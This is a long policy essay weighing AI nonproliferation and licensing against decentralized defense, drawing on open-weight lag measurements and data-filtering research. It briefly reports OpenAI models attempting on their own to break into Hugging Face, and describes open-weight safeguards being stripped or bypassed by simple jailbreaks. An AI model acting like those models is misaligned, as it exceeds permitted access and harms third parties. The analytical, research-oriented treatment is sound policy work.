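# How Feasible Is Central Control of Dangerous AI? Nonproliferation and Licensing as the Baseline for Judging Decentralized Defense

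## The claim that central control of AI is infeasible

In AI policy, nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors by restricting models, chips, knowledge or access. The word comes from nuclear diplomacy. Licensing requires government permission in advance for activities such as training, releasing, exporting or using an AI model. Together they amount to central control, in which a few authorities or companies decide who gets a capability. Most of the debate concerns the capabilities to hack the systems that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and to make biological weapons.

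The main alternative to central control is hardening, which many writers call resilience or decentralized defense. Many separate actors take measures that make attacks fail or do less harm no matter who has the AI capability, so nobody has to decide who may use AI. For example, software companies fix flaws faster, synthetic DNA sellers screen orders, and health services stockpile protective equipment.

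People who doubt that central control can work usually point to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and the developer cannot take it back.

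From this many people build an argument for relying on hardening. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will help people carry out attacks that used to need rare skill.
2. Hardening reduces the damage from such attacks but cannot stop all of them.
3. Central control is infeasible, because open weights, falling costs, copying and smuggled chips will spread the capability anyway.
4. So hardening is the best policy left.

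Step 3 is the infeasibility premise. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* (2026) states it bluntly, saying that officials in Washington want a vault they can lock, while AI is coming to resemble malware more than uranium. Step 4 reaches its conclusion by elimination, so the conclusion is no better supported than this premise. Step 4 also assumes that a government must choose one policy or the other.

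### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Central control of AI cannot be perfect. People will smuggle some chips across borders, and someone will eventually steal or publish a model. If this is what people mean when they call control infeasible, their objection also applies to hardening, which Step 2 already grants is imperfect. It is not a reason to avoid using both.

They may mean instead that control would not delay attackers long enough. Whether a delay is too short depends on how long the defenders need. Suppose, with invented figures, that electric utilities need 24 months to replace their vulnerable systems, and that attackers get a capable model 6 months after a leading company builds one. That leaves 18 months of exposure. A rule that delays the attackers by another 6 months would still leave 12 months of exposure, but that is a third less. If the utilities do nothing in the meantime,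 the rule only postpones the attack.

Or they may mean that control would take away too much liberty. A government could perhaps keep a capability from everyone by inspecting every computer in the country, but a citizen might reasonably prefer to live with the risk. In that case, people should refuse control even though it might work.

Only the shortage of time and the loss of liberty are arguments for relying on hardening alone, and both have to be argued separately for each control measure. This is because a registry of data-center chips intrudes on far fewer people than a ban on publishing models, and may delay a different set of attackers.

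### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives the most careful version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that some groups will attempt them. But she writes that a serious nonproliferation regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging", which covers the two stronger meanings.

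Her reasoning depends on what the policy targets. A frontier target is the best model at a given time. Such models cost more to train with each generation, so few organizations can build them and a government can keep track of who does. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. That level may be very expensive when a company first reaches it, but the cost then falls sharply. Toner says a capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist doesn't need the best model in the world.

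Toner illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary nuclear history in which, every year, a bomb needs less uranium, enriched to a lower level. At first, inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In her account, the falling requirements would make the regime both less effective over time and more invasive of people's liberty.

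*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar distinction a year earlier. It pointed out that rules that apply at an absolute level of capability reach ever smaller developers as costs fall, and might one day reach individual citizens, while rules that apply to the leading models of the day may stay workable for longer.

Instead of indefinite nonproliferation, Toner proposes making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, or when a developer first reaches it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train infrastructure operators, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and fund vaccines that work against whole families of pathogens. Toner is not an expert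 in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and she offers these measures as a sketch.

Policy can lengthen the buffer at both ends. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, and limited, targeted nonproliferation makes it end later. Toner favors such nonproliferation because she regards the existing interval between closed models and their open equivalents as valuable. One of the best-known essays against AI nonproliferation thus makes a large concession by recommending a modest amount of it to give hardening time to work.

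She also concedes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, "then I don't particularly like our chances". Defenders might not keep up with even a single threat if the buffer is short or critical infrastructure proves very hard to overhaul. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. These possibilities weaken step 4 of the argument, since the best policy left may not be good enough. They don't restore the case for permanent control, which fast progress would also strain.

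Toner also limits her claim to misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, and she thinks export controls on chips are much more realistic when the aim is to limit how many players can build the largest clusters. Quoting her as saying that control of AI is infeasible, without these qualifications, misrepresents her view.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort what defenders can do with the buffer. They trace harm from AI along a chain: somebody develops a capability, it diffuses, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Control acts on development and diffusion, while adaptation, as they define it, takes both as given and reduces the damage that follows. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular employees. A company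 can discourage attempts by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can make attempts fail by training staff to spot such messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in cannot trust what he has stolen.

They present all this as a complement to control, just as governments prepare for a warmer climate while also cutting emissions. They object to relying solely on restrictions. That is a weaker claim than the premise that control is infeasible, and much easier to defend.

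### Brittleness, lock-in and diverted money

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, take a stronger position. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommended resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

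They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. One technical breakthrough that made training cheap could undo nonproliferation, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its other defenses. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most. If control can gain only a few months, they say, the urgent priority is resilience.

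Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation would escalate. To enforce it seriously, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, which would mean licensing releases. New digital technologies with dangerous uses would each invite the same treatment, until emergency powers became permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of intervention to state in advance where they would stop. The request is fair, but the escalation is a prediction, and the history they recount includes a counterexample. The US government restricted encryption software and later lifted most of the restrictions.

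Two passages in the essay are in tension with its premise that central control is infeasible. The essay grants that companies' voluntary commitments to evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. It also says governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive can restrict a handful of companies by itself. So building resilience also has a feasibility problem, which a fair comparison has to count.

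Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries more about who would hold the controls. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration, in which society speeds up technologies that favor defense and do not depend on a trusted center. He wrote that licensing schemes might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of a permanent lock-in to centralized totalitarianism. In all nine Twitter polls he ran, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone to a monopoly by a single group. The samples were small, and the polls at most suggest distrust of any controller. They provide little evidence about whether control would work.

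Buterin held that only a world government could stop every small group with laptops and graphics chips from eventually building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. This is again a claim about a fixed level of capability over a long period. He was more flexible about the short term in *d/acc* (2025), where he answered critics who had told him that strong AI might be three years away and that defenses would take far longer to build.

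He would first rely on legal liability for users and for the companies that develop and deploy AI. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would accept a hardware limit that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer machines, with a chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not keep one data center running while shutting down the rest.

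These conditions answer Buterin's own objections to ordinary regulation, which he expects to exempt armies and favor one country over another. He still calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because he thinks what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. But he thinks a year or two could be very valuable if people spent it in "wartime mode". He considers temporary, worldwide and impartial control over chips both feasible and tolerable.

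The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also argues that keeping AI models with advanced hacking abilities away from bad actors may draw money and political attention from patching and other defenses, while power collects in a few companies and agencies. The think tank published it in June, after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the US government imposed its own restrictions. The piece's best evidence is that the administration tightened access while proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

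That shows that neglect and restriction occurred together, but not that one caused the other, and restricting a company's product costs a government little money. Anthropic's limited release in the same episode is a counterexample, because it let infrastructure companies find and patch their own vulnerabilities first. The Stimson piece accepts that temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos, but argues against restriction as a lasting policy.

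### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was answering the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They begin with the weaknesses of hardening. Operators of critical infrastructure often leave software unpatched for years, because the system cannot stop running or the supplier has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. In biology, treatments take far longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread. They conclude that governments should limit who gets a capability where attackers have such an advantage and the harm can be catastrophic.

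They propose three kinds of measures. The first is compute security, which means tracking advanced AI chips and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need a license naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their documented locations. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down in the wrong country. The second is information security, which protects model weights from theft and leaks and would include an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. The third is model safeguards, which means training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking customers' identities, and requiring government testing of all these safeguards.

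Hendrycks and colleagues want licenses for chips, but they prefer liability for models because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Their plan is some way from the regime that Kapoor and Narayanan predict, although the ban on virologist-level weights brings it closer. They also don't seek security that could defeat a superpower's spies, which they say would take years and drive away much of the industry's talent. They aim instead to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

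Hendrycks and colleagues expect each measure to fail sometimes, so they stack several so that one catches what another misses. This only partly answers the objection that central control is brittle. Layers help when their failures are independent. For example, a thief who gets past a company's locks may have no chips to run the model he stole. But a sharp fall in the cost of training would defeat several layers at once, since an attacker who can train a model cheaply doesn't need to steal one or get around its safeguards. In support of compute security, the paper cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing power makes better models, but not that a given ability will keep needing the same amount.

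Toner reads the paper as calling for indefinite nonproliferation. But its April 2025 version calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives policymakers time to increase societal resilience, which is close to her idea of an adaptation buffer. She had already suspected that other advocates wanted something similar, because when pressed they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two. The paper's ban on virologist-level weights, however, targets a fixed capability and has no end date, and Toner expects such rules to become more intrusive and less effective over time. The remaining dispute is over how long such a rule can stay effective, which only experience with actual controls can show.

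### Four questions for each case

Four questions therefore help assess the record of any control, and the first is how much delay it achieved. The estimates in this debate do not all cover the same interval. Buterin's five years and Toner's couple of years are the time until a capability fits on a personal computer, while Kapoor and Narayanan's few months are the time until the public can get it in any form. A control should also get credit only for the delay it added beyond what cost and difficulty would have caused anyway.

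Feasibility also depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to hold back terrorists but not a superpower. A control that a rival state evades in months may keep out a small group for years, so calling it simply a success or a failure hides that difference.

Central control costs money, reduces liberty and concentrates power. It also hinders some people who would have used the capability for good. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to discuss virology, which may hinder a bioterrorist but certainly hinders students and scientists trying to fight disease.

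Delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. A government that restricts a model but neglects its own defenses may have taken on the burdens of control for nothing. At the end of June 2026, US officials lifted that month's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, then urged the administration to use the time before the next such model to hire technical staff, build resilience and settle how to evaluate open-source models.

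## Open-weight models and how far they trail the frontier

So far, open-weight models have reached each level of ability some months after the best closed models did. The longer this lag, the more time defenders have. Whether a company or a government could lengthen it depends on what causes it.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers ask the model to do. It can automatically block dangerous requests, close accounts, limit the strongest version to customers it has vetted, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. These controls work only while users have to go through the company's servers. Once the weights are public, people can run and share their own copies, which keep working even if the company later publishes a safer version.

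The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the release of models with dangerous hacking skills as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that stays in place when the weights are released, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily.

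Recent open-weight models have not refused much to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Its successor, GLM-5.3, did little better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but government testers have reported similar weaknesses in other Chinese models.

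The permanence of open-weight models worries AISI, but it is also part of their appeal. An organization can rely on such a model for years because no company can change or discontinue it. The organization can also adapt the model to a specialized task and run it without sending data to a supplier. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

### The UK study of the lag

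AISI tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and V4-Pro from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

The first set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, working out what a compiled program does, or attacking weak cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited people with a technical background and little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.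 The expert-level result rests on only eight tasks, though these are the most relevant to attacks few people could carry out unaided.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a corporate network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new.

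AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run through the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A criminal could make about 70 attempts at the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with an Opus model, though V4-Pro would get less far in each.

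AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI used only a few of these networks, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The results also do not measure ability in biology or any other field outside hacking.

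GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood in February 2026. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, while the weights were still private, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment placed the model's cyber capabilities above those of GLM-5.2 and well below those of the leading American models.

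ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known vulnerabilities into a working attack. The vulnerabilities are in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the top of the scale, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

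On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. The danger of a one-in-ten success rate depends on the target. An attacker can try again in a simulation, but each failed attempt on a real network may alert someone.

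The two institutes ran only a few tests and called the results preliminary. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. With those safeguards on, the closed US models will block many of an ordinary criminal's requests, so the weaker open-weight model may be the best one he can use.

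Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that it resembled Mythos Preview in its strong ability to build complete attacks by itself. Closed models had shown this ability in April, which suggests that open-weight models trailed by four to five months on this ability. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, later found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. It did so by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

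Epoch AI's own overall estimate is longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined hacking tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That means models from about February, before Mythos Preview existed, if the gap is counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, or from March or April if it is counted back from October. So the two assessments may differ on how good GLM-5.3 is, or only on the date from which they measure the gap.

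### Why the measures differ

Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on November 4, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Most earlier releases fall between the two, including Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

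Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the average lag behind the frontier on Epoch's general index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

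| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, early 2026 | average of the best | 4 months |
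| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Lag estimates vary partly because they are measured on different dates. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. For a fixed capability, 64 days is the right figure, since it measures how long that level of ability was available only in closed models. But a lag at release can be measured only for levels that an open-weight model has already reached. The levels above Kimi K3.1 Pro were still closed in December, so their lag was unknown and growing. An average of past lags is weak evidence of how long those levels will stay closed.

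How far a model trails the frontier also depends on the skill being tested. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, but Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. Within a day of its launch, it ranked first on a popular leaderboard for building websites, yet it completed no attacks at the top level of ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on the answers of Claude models, which block advanced hacking requests, so it learned their other skills but not advanced hacking. The US government has accused Moonshot of such copying, but this explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results is still a conjecture.

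The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. The gap also seems to vanish on old tests once every good model gets nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* dealt with this by using different tests for different periods and setting the best score in each to 100.

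Even on recent tests, the lag can almost disappear depending on which index is used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October, it scored 55 on another widely used index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. That would lengthen the adaptation buffer, which in Toner's account can start when a developer first reaches a capability. If a company withholds a model for six weeks, or shares it only with defenders during that time, the buffer is six weeks longer than the lag between public releases.

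The evidence for 2026 supports a lag between open-weight models and the frontier of roughly four to seven months for hacking and two to six for general ability. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months at most is about right for general ability and somewhat low for hacking. In four to seven months, a browser maker can fix many flaws, but an electric utility that has to replace old equipment can make little progress. The lag exists because the best models are hard and expensive to build and because the companies that build them choose to keep the weights private, not because of any law. It would disappear if Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model.

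### Whether release is inevitable

For now, then, the lag depends on decisions by the few companies that can train open-weight models near the frontier, led by Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States. These models can be very large, with Kimi K3.1 Pro having about three trillion parameters.

These companies can delay publishing weights for safety reasons. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners got the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use. The two-week delay gave defenders little time.

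Chinese companies publish their weights largely for commercial reasons. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes similar motives at the national level. Open weights help make up for a shortage of computing power that, according to leading Chinese founders, leaves the country about two years behind. They also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, and let China take advantage of the fact that the US has no legal means of regulating published weights. If these accounts are right, Chinese companies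 might publish less once they had enough chips to serve their customers themselves.

The Chinese government could also stop open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says Beijing can certainly prevent a company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so it must at least have tolerated Kimi K3's release. The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech called for monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) discusses the speech alongside a Reuters report from earlier that month, which said the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as a ban on public release.

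At that stage, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. By August, Cheung and Wang saw officials moving toward a tiered system in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China.

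On October 16 China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when users abroad reach a model through websites, apps or paid connections to a company's servers. One stated aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software by themselves. The draft is much softer on open source than the July discussions suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. That exemption might encourage companies to publish early.

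In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read the draft as a possible shift away from China's long embrace of open weights. Moonshot nevertheless published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the ministry was still taking comments. The draft would establish that publishing weights can require a license, which is a large step in principle, but its practical effect depends on how readily officials grant licenses.

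Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a strict Chinese policy would add to the public's lag behind the frontier. On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind and the best American one was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the public would have been about 12 weeks further behind on general ability. Chinese restrictions could not delay capabilities that are already public, and Amazon or another company might move faster without Chinese competitors, but 12 weeks is still a substantial addition to a three-month lag.

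The main difficulty is that if five companies can build a model and four keep it closed, the fifth can still release it to everyone. R Street's *Model Panic* therefore asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere. A commentator in Lawfare went further in July, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk. That description is fair if nobody coordinates, but it does not show that coordination is impossible while the parties are two governments and perhaps a dozen companies. The obstacle is political for now, and it would become technical only if such models became cheap enough for many more developers to build.

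The US government has so far not restricted published weights. Its short-lived export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models but exempted published ones. A ban on publishing weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The launch of Kimi K3 turned this into a public quarrel among American companies. On July 24 a group led by Microsoft published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which put the group at odds with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Their work now supports most of the internet, and the US military uses it. The letter presents it as a shared foundation on which generations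 of American engineers have built.

The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is strongest on innovation and weaker on security. Thousands of people can read open-source code, find a flaw and repair it, and honest users then install the repair. Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights in the same way, and a criminal who wants that ability has no reason to install an update that removes it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) nonetheless holds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. It also warns that American rules penalizing open weights would give other countries the lead in open-weight models. Judging by the lag, other countries have largely taken that lead already, without any such rules.

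Open weights can help defenders directly. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack. Fasano and colleagues are alarmed by GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can also help people who secure systems.

Critics of open weights have different worries. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, is concerned about the kind of society they would create, and said that a world dominated by open-weight models might lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. Anthropic is also concerned about misuse. It gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and Fasano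 and colleagues describe this as a head start that ended when GLM-5.3 arrived. Both companies sell closed models and gain if open ones become harder to publish, but many of their opponents also have something to sell, so motive is a poor guide to which side is right.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which people named "Black October", seemed to be the first large test of these warnings. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize and reconsidered his earlier views. He also thought the heavy strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, since more people were now patching. The episode is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because attackers and defenders also had closed models.

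### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer might be able to publish a model without its dangerous knowledge by leaving that material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of knowledge about such threats, but just as well on unrelated subjects.

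More importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after the main training had failed with less than a tenth as much training, probably because they leave the knowledge in the model and only discourage its use, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

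The method has limits, some of which the paper reports. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone provides it, for instance through a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the information that was removed. Developers have to filter the data before training, so the method cannot be applied to models that are already public.

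Filtering dangerous material out of training data works better for biology than for hacking. Much of what makes a pathogen dangerous is specialized knowledge found in a small part of the scientific literature. Skill at attacking software overlaps heavily with skill at writing and repairing it, which is what most customers pay for. Kimi K3 may be an accidental test of filtering for hacking. If The Decoder is right about its training, a lack of hacking material limited its ability to build complete attacks, but it still got through the simulated corporate network once in ten tries.

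Filtering could also make rules on publication less burdensome. Hendrycks and colleagues want to ban the publication of weights for models that match expert virologists, and a company could filter its model to stay below that line while keeping its other capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more general approach, in which how openly a model is released depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks. AISI said in July that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. All of these methods need the developer's cooperation, and one company's filtering doesn't protect the public if a competitor publishes an equally capable unfiltered model.

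## The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training a model near the frontier is so expensive that only a handful of companies can do it. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, so many more developers will eventually be able to reach today's level. An agreement between two governments and a dozen companies would then no longer cover everyone who could build and publish such a model. Published estimates of how fast the cost falls range from about 2-fold to as much as 1,000-fold per year, partly because researchers measure different costs.

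### Why the cost falls

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which people in the field call compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to ability into two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h turns dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a turns operations into performance and depends on algorithms, meaning the model's design and training method. Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same performance costs less each year. Better training data has a similar effect, because a model can learn as much from less text.

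Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing power each year since 2023. A widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance in language models 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the same period from experiments and got about 2.1-fold. Multiplying either figure by the improvement in chips implies that the cost of training a model to a given performance falls roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year.

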